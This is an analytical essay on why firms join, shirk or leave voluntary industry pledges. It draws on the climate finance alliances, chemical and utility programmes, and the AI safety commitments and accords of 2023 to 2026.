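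*Corporate Social Responsibility for Kids' Sake* (Cohen and Huang, 2012) models how the two largest cereal makers would respond to a pledge not to advertise high-sugar cereals to children, using one cereal from each. The paper estimates buyers' preferences from the purchases of about 14,000 households, then calculates each firm's best series of decisions. A member whose cereal had too much sugar could improve the recipe, which would cost between $100,000 and $1 million or more, or stop advertising the cereal to children.

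In the model, General Mills stops advertising immediately and benefits from the good publicity while it works on its recipe. Kellogg's earns more from its advertising, so it stays outside, improves its cereal gradually and joins only when the cereal meets the standard. This pushes General Mills to hurry its improvements. Both reach the standard in about 18 months, and the market settles after about three years.

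Both companies actually joined at the start. This doesn't quite refute the model, because members could set their own nutrition criteria until 2011, which made signing easier than meeting the model's fixed standard. Cohen and Huang were also simulating decisions, not testing when firms had joined. Their model does show that rivals can join at different times without copying each other, because advertising is worth more to one of them. The actual dates suggest, more simply, that the first three joined because the government had just put pressure on all of them.

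### Running the model backwards

Thresholds can explain why firms leave as well as why they join. Granovetter mentions a "reverse bandwagon", in which some rioters wander off and others then stop too. Suppose a pledge has 20 members, and each will leave once a certain number of others have left. If one member has a threshold of 0, another of 1, and so on up to 19, the first exit triggers the second, the second triggers the third, and eventually all 20 leave. But if the firm with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first firm would leave.

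In the accelerating pledge with all 20 members, each firm's signature is worth $4.4 million to it and costs $2 million, so nobody leaves. If a hostile government punishes members that do business in its country, 11 of them might quit. The other nine face no punishment, but with so few members each firm's signature is worth only $1.9 million to it, so they would quit too. If only ten firms had quit, each remaining firm's signature would still have been worth $2.1 million to it, and all ten would have stayed.

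A decelerating pledge, in which each new signature adds less than the one before, is steadier. When one of its 11 members leaves, another signature is again worth more than it costs, so a free-rider may join as a replacement.

Members are also slower to leave once they have spent money on meeting the commitment. If members had bought equipment that cut the yearly cost of staying from $2 million to $1.5 million, membership of the accelerating pledge would have to fall to seven, rather than nine, before the rest left.

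### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The finance arm of the United Nations Environment Programme launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 21 April 2021. Members promised to cut the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050 and to set their first targets for 2030 within 18 months of joining. The table's counts for dates after the launch are approximate.

| Date | What had happened | Members |
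|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Launch | 43 |
| November 2021 | UN climate summit in Glasgow | More than 90 |
| November 2022 | Growth slowing | 120 |
| Late 2024 | Peak | 145 |
| Early January 2025 | The six largest US banks had left | 140 |
| April 2025 | Large Canadian and Japanese banks had left | Just under 130 |
| August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS had left | 120 |
| 3 October 2025 | Members had voted to end the alliance | – |

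Membership roughly doubled in the first seven months, then grew more and more slowly. The Glasgow climate summit gave banks a common deadline, and JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Canada's six largest banks joined in the month before it. They may also have been copying each other, but the summit is enough to explain the timing.

GLS, a small German bank with strict ethical rules, made the first notable exit from the alliance in early 2023. It found the alliance too weak because other members were still financing fossil fuels, but no wave of exits followed.

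Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Wells Fargo followed on 20 December, Citigroup and Bank of America on 31 December, Morgan Stanley on 2 January 2025 and JPMorgan on 7 January. Canada's six largest banks left in the second half of January. The Australian bank Macquarie left in February, and Japan's three largest banks had left by early April.

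In April the remaining members loosened the rules. They no longer had to align their lending with a 1.5°C limit on global warming and could aim for "well below" 2°C instead. Banks kept leaving, with HSBC going in July and Barclays and UBS in early August. On 27 August the alliance suspended its work and asked members to vote on replacing it with a set of guidelines that banks could use without joining anything. The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

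Fewer than a fifth of the members had left by then, but they included most of the world's largest investment banks, so the loss mattered far more than a count of members would show.

### The insurers' alliance

Insurers had been through much the same thing two years earlier. Eight large European insurers and reinsurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in July 2021, and it grew to about 30 members. Munich Re left on 31 March 2023, saying that membership exposed it to legal risk under competition law. Zurich and Hannover Re left in April.

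On 15 May, 23 US state attorneys general wrote to the members questioning whether the alliance was legal. Within two weeks Swiss Re, Allianz, SCOR and AXA, which chaired the alliance, had all left. In July the alliance stopped requiring members to set targets. In April 2024, with about a dozen members remaining, the UN replaced it with a discussion forum.

The insurers' alliance lost more than half its members, while most banks stayed until the vote. One reason may be that the attorneys general wrote to all the insurers at once. Another may be the alliance's size, since each exit from a group of 30 is easier to notice and leaves the remaining members more exposed.

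### Chain reaction or common cause

American officials had given both groups a reason to leave. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents about the banking alliance from the six largest US banks. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers, accusing them of using climate goals to reduce the supply of coal. The Texas attorney general was also reviewing whether alliance members could keep underwriting government bonds in the state, and ended several reviews after the banks left. Membership had once brought good publicity, but it now carried legal and commercial risks that non-members did not face.

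This common cause explains the American exits well. All six banks left between the election and the inauguration, and all had faced the same investigation. They had put up with it for two years, so the prospect of a hostile federal government probably prompted them to leave. But they didn't all leave on the same day, so a chain reaction may also have contributed. Each exit made the next one less conspicuous and left fewer American members for politicians to attack.

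Exits elsewhere are harder to explain by American politics alone. Several of the Canadian, Japanese and British banks that left have large businesses in the United States, but so do Santander and Deutsche Bank, which were still members when the alliance suspended its work. National Bank of Canada does most of its business at home, yet it left with its Canadian rivals. The strongest evidence for a chain reaction is Barclays' explanation that most global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its plans. A firm with an exit threshold would give almost exactly this reason, but so might a bank that had yielded to political pressure and would rather not admit it.

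Asset managers had a similar alliance with more than 300 members. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left it on 9 January 2025, and *Decarbonization Commitments* (Kacperczyk, 2025) dates the suspension of the alliance's work to 13 January. Four days is too short for hundreds of members to react one by one. The organisers, under the same pressure that had driven BlackRock out, apparently decided that the alliance couldn't carry on as before without its largest member.

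Political and legal pressure probably started the exits, and the loss of the largest members then gave others a reason to follow. The insurers' exits also fit this account. Munich Re left over competition law before the attorneys general wrote their letter, and most of the later exits came within days of the letter.

Goodin's argument about movements suggests that spare members can protect a pledge against a few unrelated exits. They protected these alliances much less, because so many of the largest members depended on American business and the same officials could frighten them at the same time.

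## Signing without complying

The banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance did so publicly. A member that no longer wants to honor a pledge can often shirk more quietly, by staying on the list of signatories but no longer doing the work. Other firms sign without ever intending to comply. Both kinds of shirking carry little risk where nobody checks compliance.

A pledge without checks may appeal most to the firms its founders least want, and this may be a bigger problem than a few lazy members. Economists call it adverse selection. The usual example is health insurance sold to everyone at one price, which appeals most to people who expect to be ill.

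### Why careless firms want the name

Suppose ten careful firms set up a safety pledge whose standard they already meet. Customers and regulators know roughly what share of the members comply, but not which ones. Membership is worth $8 million a year to a firm if every member complies, $4 million if half do, and so on in proportion. A careful firm could instead leave, pay its own auditors and prove its record to customers, which would be worth $3 million a year. A careless firm has no good record to prove, so the pledge is its only way to look careful, and signing costs it almost nothing.

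Each careless member lowers s in the joining inequality for everyone. Ten careless members cut the value of the name from $8 million to $4 million, and 16 cut it to about $3.1 million. When a seventeenth signs, the value falls just below $3 million, and a careful firm does better alone. When one leaves, the share of members that comply falls, which gives the other nine even more reason to leave. The pledge ends up with 17 careless members and a worthless name.

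Real pledges probably decay more slowly, because outsiders may take years to learn how members behave. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme without checks as a "smoke screen" that makes firms look alike. Such a programme can also protect a member that has an accident, because the member can point to the pledge as evidence that it took care.

### Responsible Care without inspectors

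King and Lenox tested this on Responsible Care, which the main American association of chemical makers adopted in October 1989. The industry's reputation had worsened sharply after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for cutting pollution, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Firms graded their own progress each year, and the association had not expelled anyone for doing badly. Defenders of the programme expected firms to improve even without penalties, because a chief executive might be embarrassed in front of the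 others, managers might come to see pollution differently, and firms could learn from each other's methods.

King and Lenox used the public register of toxic releases to follow 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and product. They measured how well known each firm was by asking business students which companies they had heard of.

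The members were larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals than other firms, which fits Olson's view that firms with the most at stake will contribute. But they also polluted more than similar firms in the same line of business. That alone doesn't show that they joined to hide, because dirty firms also have the most to learn, and a programme that recruited them and cut their pollution would be a success.

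More damagingly, members didn't clean up faster. Before 1990, the association's members had been cutting emissions at about the same rate as other firms. From 1990, other firms' yearly cuts grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' cuts grew by only about 2. Members also improved more slowly than similar firms, though this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. That stricter test can use only the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence about the founders. King and Lenox conclude cautiously that the programme had no positive effect on its members' rate of improvement.

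Members might have seemed to pollute more only because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox accept this possibility, and more careful reporting could also explain some of the members' slower improvement.

However, they found no sign that the pledge was unravelling. The firms that joined after 1990 resembled the existing members, and clean firms weren't leaving. One likely reason is that leaving Responsible Care meant leaving the trade association and losing its lobbying and other services. Such benefits can keep careful firms in a pledge even as its reputation declines.

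Researchers who later followed 3,278 plants until 2001 reached a harsher conclusion. Firms that already belonged to the association in 1989 had to adopt the programme whatever they thought of it, so the researchers used earlier membership to help separate the programme's effect from firms' reasons for joining. They estimated that belonging to Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. In an earlier draft, they had found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in pollution intensity, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the effect is therefore doubtful, but they did not find that the programme reduced pollution in either the draft or the later paper.

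### What outside certification changed

The association responded to its critics. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, the programme's vice president, wrote that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to run a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed a certificate from an independent auditor.

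This gave researchers a good natural test. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at similar plants outside the programme. It found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect on average.

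These results suggest that inspection alone may not stop shirking. Serious accidents are rare, so a study could easily miss a modest improvement, and some members may have started to clean up when the association announced the changes in 2002. But the most likely explanation is that auditors were checking the wrong thing. An auditor can confirm that a factory has a written procedure, a trained manager and a yearly review, but the factory can have all of these without cutting its emissions.

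INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, has a stronger check on its members. According to King and Lenox, it has twice given its own assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered it shut down. They suspect that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can punish members. A trade association can't easily do the punishing itself, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may penalise each other.

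### Members who arrive late

Firms that join a pledge late have already seen what happens to members that do nothing. Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, looked for signs of this in WasteWise, which the EPA started in 1994 to reduce ordinary rubbish from offices and factories. Members paid no fee and promised to set goals and report their results every year, but the EPA didn't punish those that failed to report. In 1999, only about 150 of the more than 900 members reported.

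Delmas and Keller sent all 947 members a questionnaire in the winter of 1999–2000 and got 106 replies. Members were more likely to report if they had joined to improve their relations with the EPA and learn about reducing waste, or if their chief executive supported the programme, and less likely if they said they had joined because it was free.

Late joiners also reported less, but only those that joined in 1999 were significantly less likely to report than the founding members of 1994. Delmas and Keller began their survey in December 1999, when some of the 1999 joiners may not yet have had a year's results to submit. The sample was also small, and an unusually high share of it, 64 of 106 firms, said they were reporting. Firms that file no report may also still be recycling their waste.

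The evidence from electricity companies is better because it measures what they did. The US Department of Energy and the industry's trade associations set up the Climate Challenge programme in the mid-1990s to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Companies that joined chose their own targets for 2000, faced no penalty for missing them, and could quit at any time.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho, in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, compared 61 companies that signed at the opening ceremony in March 1995, 21 that signed later and 51 that never did. They estimated what made a company join early, late or not at all, then used those estimates to explain changes in the companies' carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity between 1996 and 2000.

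| | Early joiners | Late joiners |
|---|---|---|
| Political pressure before joining | More than late joiners and non-members | About the same as non-members |
| Belonged to the main trade association | More often than the others | No more often than non-members |
| Earlier spending on the environment | More than late joiners and non-members | Less than non-members |
| Cut emission rates more than non-members | Yes | No |

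Members as a group did no better than non-members. A researcher who compared only the two groups would have concluded that the programme had no effect, although most members seem to have acted.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho think that the late joiners signed to avoid criticism. Nine months after the opening ceremony, a campaign group listed Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Staying out had become embarrassing, and signing was easy. In October 1996 the government announced that members had promised to deal with about 44 million tonnes of carbon, nearly half of the cut the country had pledged. A company that joined after that could reasonably expect the programme to succeed without its help.

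The size of the effect is hard to believe. By the study's estimates, a typical early joiner's emissions fell from 0.67 to 0.42 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in five years, a drop of more than a third in an industry whose power stations last for decades. State politics may also have pushed the early joiners to cut emissions whether or not they had signed, and with only 21 late joiners, a small improvement among them could easily have gone undetected. The study is still the best evidence that the first firms to sign a pledge differ from the later ones. The EPA often recruits admired companies first, hoping others will follow, but Delmas and Montes-Sancho warn that the others may sign without making the same improvements.

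### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven AI companies signed eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only if they found public evidence. Two of them independently scored every company, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

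The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple did worst with 13. Companies that signed in July averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed in September averaged 45. The table breaks this gap down by commitment, using Wang and colleagues' scores for each company.

| Commitment | July signatories | September signatories |
|---|---|---|
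| Labelling AI-made sound and images | 100% | 97% |
| Publishing what models can and can't do | 76% | 61% |
| Sharing information about risks | 75% | 38% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 71% | 6% |
| Research on risks to society | 71% | 41% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 57% | 21% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% |
| Protecting model weights | 38% | 13% |

Labelling scored highest across all 16 companies, at 92 per cent. That score is inflated because the eight companies that make no sound or images got full marks. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, which was still the best result for any commitment.

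Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's controls. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results, because Palantir gets zero in one place and full marks in the other. If the zero is correct, every September signatory scored zero on this commitment.

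The date of signing may have little to do with the gap between the July and September signatories, although the gap resembles the one among the electricity companies. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most capable models, and these six had the highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, less than the September average. Inflection is only one case, so this isn't conclusive, but the kind of company seems to predict the score better than the date does. The September signatories also may not have chosen to wait, since the White House collected signatures in rounds.

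Company size doesn't explain the gap well. Apple and Nvidia, among the largest companies in the world, scored 13 and 50 per cent, far behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which were much smaller.

A better explanation is that the White House wrote the commitments for companies that build the most powerful models, then asked other kinds of company to sign nearly the same text. Wang and colleagues note that a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a firm that mostly doesn't develop models. But the poor fit doesn't explain everything. Almost any software company can pay outsiders who find flaws in its AI products, yet the September signatories scored one point out of a possible 16 on that commitment. Salesforce, for example, pays outsiders who find flaws but doesn't say whether this includes flaws in its AI. So some signatories were probably shirking, or at least indifferent, as well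 as being asked to sign a pledge that didn't suit them.

Scores based on public documents can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that keeps its commitments without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. The scores can also be too generous. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same government consortium, and Meta got one for protecting children although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse.

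A bigger limitation is that Wang and colleagues didn't score companies that never signed, or the signatories' conduct before July 2023. OpenAI might have scored the same 83 per cent without any pledge. The study is useful evidence of how much companies were willing to show, but not of whether signing changed what they did. Its evidence also ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover the companies' behaviour since then.

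### What happens when members pay for enforcement

Strict enforcement can increase, rather than reduce, the number of firms that join a pledge in Dawson and Segerson's model, where an industry must meet a pollution target or pay a tax. Dawson and Segerson assumed that members do what they promised. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, dropped that assumption and made the members pay an independent inspector, who audits some of them at random and fines any that emit too much.

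In the earlier example, an industry of ten firms must cut its total emissions from 100 units to 80, or pay a tax that would leave each firm with 64. If enforcement costs nothing, four firms join.

Now suppose the fine is 20 for every unit above a member's limit. A member with k − 1 partners has to cut 20/k units. Emitting one unit more than its limit would earn it about 40/k, so the chance of an audit multiplied by the fine must be at least that much. The chance therefore has to be 2/k, which means two audits in total however many members there are. If one audit costs A, each member pays 2A/k, and the pledge is worth joining only if

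100 − (20/k)² − 2A/k ≥ 64

| Cost of one audit | Members | Profit of each member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 75 |
| 30 | 5 | 72 |
| 80 | 7 | 69 |
| 150 | 10 | 66 |
| 170 | No pledge | 64, after tax |

When audits cost more, the pledge needs more members to share the cost, and it still depends on every one of them. If audits cost more than 160, the firms would rather pay the tax, even if all ten could share the cost. McEvoy and Stranlund therefore find that expensive enforcement prevents some pledges from forming but enlarges those that do form. If the government pays for the audits instead, membership drops back to four.

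According to the same paper, such a pledge can be better for society than the tax, but only if the industry's inspector is much better than the government at catching offenders or can impose much larger fines. INPO, whose inspectors had run reactors themselves, might meet that condition, but an association that has never expelled anybody is less likely to.

The result depends on the threatened tax, which keeps firms from leaving. Where firms join only for the reputation that membership brings, an inspector will drive off those that never meant to comply, and careful members should welcome that. In the safety pledge example, ten careless firms, half the members, had cut the value of that reputation to each careful firm from $8 million to $4 million. Removing them would restore the $8 million, so each careful firm would gain even if it had to pay $3 million for the inspector.

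### Weak pledges as a first step

Some people accept all this but still favour weak pledges, arguing that a sponsor can recruit firms with an easy pledge and ask for more later. Delmas and Keller see a case for tolerating some free-riders if that brings in a wider range of firms, and suggest membership levels that reserve the best rewards for the best performers.

There is some evidence for this. Responsible Care began with self-grading and later adopted outside audits. The AI pledges have also moved from the unchecked commitments of 2023 to the independent audits in the accord of September 2026. A weak pledge may also raise expectations of every firm in the industry. The American chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it. But the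 public register of releases was new in those years, and the EPA ran its 33/50 programme for part of the period, so Responsible Care may have contributed little.

The evidence against seems stronger to me than the evidence for, at least where a pledge has no timetable for becoming stricter. Responsible Care took more than 15 years to require certificates from all its members, and the certificates then made no measurable difference on average.

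A weak pledge can also take the place of a law. The electricity industry created Climate Challenge partly for this purpose, and the Department of Energy wrote on the programme's website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". A year after the launch, the president of the main trade association praised the programme and promised to keep opposing mandatory cuts. Delmas and Montes-Sancho did not test whether the programme prevented a law. If it did, whatever that law would have achieved was lost, and the late joiners contributed to the loss by making the programme look bigger than it was.

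Sponsors can make even a weak pledge harder to abuse by tying its rewards to something outsiders can see. WasteWise let members advertise their membership whether or not they reported, and by Delmas and Keller's count, members who filed no report could still get four of the six benefits they had joined for. The EPA could have let firms use the programme's name only after they reported, which would have burdened honest members very little.

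## Which technology firms signed which pledges, and which theory fits

Since 2018 the same few technology companies have had to decide several times whether to sign a pledge, on quite different terms. Signing is weak evidence of what a firm will do, but it does show what the firm chose. A firm's size and products usually change little between pledges, so when it signs one and turns down another, the reason probably lies in the pledge or the politics around it. Comparisons between firms are harder to interpret because firms differ in many ways at once.

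### Five pledges

The oldest of the five pledges is the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft led the effort, and 34 companies signed in April 2018. They promised to protect all their customers from cyberattacks, to give users better tools for defending themselves, to work together on security, and not to help any government attack innocent civilians or businesses. Facebook (now Meta), Cisco, Oracle and SAP were among the founders, while Amazon, Apple and Google stayed out. Membership later passed 150.

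The White House collected its first AI commitments in July 2023. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

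These commitments covered less than they seemed to. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful than the company's existing best. The version that the first seven firms signed covered only models more powerful than any released at the time, which a company like Adobe might never have built. The firms also intended the commitments to lapse once regulations covered much the same issues.

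The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including China's Zhipu AI, and Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. This promise is weaker than it sounds because each company chose its own level.

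The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, differs because it is backed by a law. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, to respect copyright and, for the most advanced models, to manage serious risks. The code has a chapter on each of these duties and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign.

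Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It asks developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, for four layers of control. According to the Hindustan Times, a company should monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. Stan (2026) points out in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the one-page text sets no penalties and no timetable.

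According to CNA (2026), the six signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then.

### Who signed what

In the table, "No" means only that the firm isn't among the signatories, and a dash means the firm didn't exist when the pledge opened. The first seven firms all develop competing general-purpose models.

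| Firm | Cybersecurity Tech Accord, at launch (2018) | White House commitments (2023–24) | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code (September 2026) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No, but attended |
| Microsoft | Yes | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No, but attended |
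| Meta | Yes | July 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | – | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | September 2023 | Joined later | No | Yes |
| IBM | No | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | – | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Palantir | No | September 2023 | No | No | No, but attended |
| Mistral AI | – | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inflection | – | July 2023 | Yes | No | No |
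| Apple | No | July 2024 | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all four AI pledges. They don't help much in choosing between theories, since almost any theory can explain a firm that always signs. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are more useful because they signed some pledges but not others. Meta turned down the EU code but signed the Accord. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed one of the code's three chapters and all of the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, then attended the White House lunch without signing the Accord.

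The Seoul pledge is the only AI pledge that all seven leading developers signed, and under it each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk.

### Why the EU's list got shorter

In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. By 1 August the Commission listed only 21, plus xAI, and the list was the same length in September. Eight names had gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One name, AI Studio Delta, was new.

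The European Commission doesn't seem to have explained the change, but its rules allow at least three explanations. Its *General FAQ* says that a signatory may withdraw at any time, so the eight may have left. It also says that the Commission publishes a signature only if the signatory agrees, so some of them may still be members whose names are no longer public. And only firms that provide a general-purpose model, or might do so in future, can sign, so the Commission may have decided that some of the eight were ineligible.

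The Commission's power to fine model developers was due to begin on 2 August 2026, which may explain the timing. That date would have given a small firm that had signed mainly for publicity a reason to reconsider, and the Commission a reason to tidy its records. It seems slightly more likely that the Commission tidied its records than that eight firms separately reconsidered, but this is a guess.

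Either way, the code lost a quarter of its members, but that figure alone is misleading. None of the eight was a major developer, and every large company on the April list was still there in September. This differs from the departures that ended the bankers' climate alliance.

### What the firms said

In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said it hoped the code would help Europeans get secure, first-rate AI tools, but it remained worried that the code and the Act would slow down AI in Europe. Anthropic was more positive and said the code supported transparency, safety and accountability. OpenAI linked its signature to its plans for growth in Europe. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said beforehand that his company wanted to be supportive and welcomed the regulator's direct contact with industry. Amazon's reasons are not known.

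Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI said it supported the safety chapter, but said other parts would harm innovation and the copyright rules were an overreach. These two are the most specific of the stated reasons, and both concern what the code would require.

The reasons for signing the Accord are vaguer. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had been asking for government guardrails, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so they may have seen the Accord as better than nothing. Google's, Nvidia's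 and xAI's specific reasons are not known.

The biggest unanswered question is why Microsoft and Amazon did not join the Accord. Neither company's reason seems to be public. It is also not known why Amazon, Apple and Google stayed out of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord in 2018.

### Marking the explanations

The next table shows how well each of six explanations fits the three split choices. A hit means the explanation would have led us to expect the choice, and a half means it fits only part of the choice.

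| Explanation | What it predicts | Meta: Accord, not EU code | xAI: part of EU code, all of Accord | Microsoft and Amazon: EU code, not Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group success | Firms sign the pledge most likely to work | Miss | Miss | Hit |
| Need for unity | Firms sign together or not at all | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Threat of regulation | Firms sign to keep a law away, though some free-ride | Hit | Hit | Half |
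| Members-only benefits | Firms sign where members get more | Miss | Miss | Hit |
| Cost of the terms | Firms sign where the terms ask less of them | Hit | Hit | Miss |
| Imitation | Firms sign what their rivals have signed | Miss | Half | Miss |

Several of these marks are debatable, and adding them up would give a false sense of precision. No explanation gets all three right.

### Group success and unity

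A firm that cared mainly about the group's success should have preferred the EU code to the Accord, as Microsoft and Amazon apparently did. This prediction assumes that the code was more likely to work, which seems reasonable because the code is detailed and a regulator oversees it, whereas the Accord set no penalties.

Meta preferred the Accord to the code, and Microsoft had the opposite preference, so no single ranking of the pledges by their chance of success can explain both choices. The companies must have expected or wanted different things, or decided on some other basis.

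The companies may well have wanted different things. If Meta would count the Accord as a success because it kept stricter rules away, then Meta may have been quite confident in it. This explanation makes the theory consistent with the companies' choices, but since nobody has measured what each company hoped for, the theory could then fit almost any choice.

The belief that everyone is needed fits these cases even less well. Neither the code nor the Accord required a minimum number of members. The code went ahead without Meta, and the Accord without Microsoft and Amazon. In the laboratory games of Kosfeld and colleagues, players often refused to set up an institution that left someone outside. These companies didn't insist on including everyone, although Zuckerberg's remark about the whole industry suggests he at least hoped for it.

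This is a weak test of unity, though, because neither pledge really depends on every firm signing. If six companies hire good auditors, those six become safer whatever Microsoft does. Unity should matter much more when a pledge commits firms to holding back a product, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its implied promise to pause. Anthropic could still sign the Accord even though two large developers had not, because the Accord requires checks rather than delay.

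### The threat of regulation

In Dawson and Segerson's model, a government offers to hold off on intervening in an industry if enough firms act. The White House offered no such bargain in 2023. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and announced that an executive order was coming. Firms could still have hoped to influence that order by cooperating, but they had no reason to think that signing would prevent it.

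The EU code doesn't fit the model either, because the AI Act was already law and a firm's decision to sign or refuse couldn't change that.

The Accord comes much closer. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was considering a national AI regulator that would have tested advanced models for security risks before their release. It was modeled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, following a report in Politico, says that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the idea. Musk preferred a looser, voluntary body proposed by the investor David Sacks and modeled on Hollywood's trade association.

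Zuckerberg objected to the regulator in a phone call with Trump in the week of 17 August. He argued that anyone appointed to it should share the president's light-touch approach, but didn't ask Trump to drop the plan, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026).

About a month later, Zuckerberg sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner and discussed worries about AI regulation with him. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea of the Accord to that conversation. Zuckerberg then discussed some principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and circulated a draft. Huang gathered support among the other guests before the lunch. Stan adds that, according to two of Politico's sources, Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

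The man who wrote the first draft had objected to a regulator six weeks earlier. This sequence is about as close as the public record comes to showing that a firm backed a pledge to avoid something stricter. The case resembles the model of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in which firms cut pollution just enough to make a law less attractive.

Firms faced other possible threats too. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) describes industry leaders as preparing for a Congress controlled by the Democrats. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, mentions that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating several leading AI companies. It also mentions a government task force on whether existing liability laws could apply to them.

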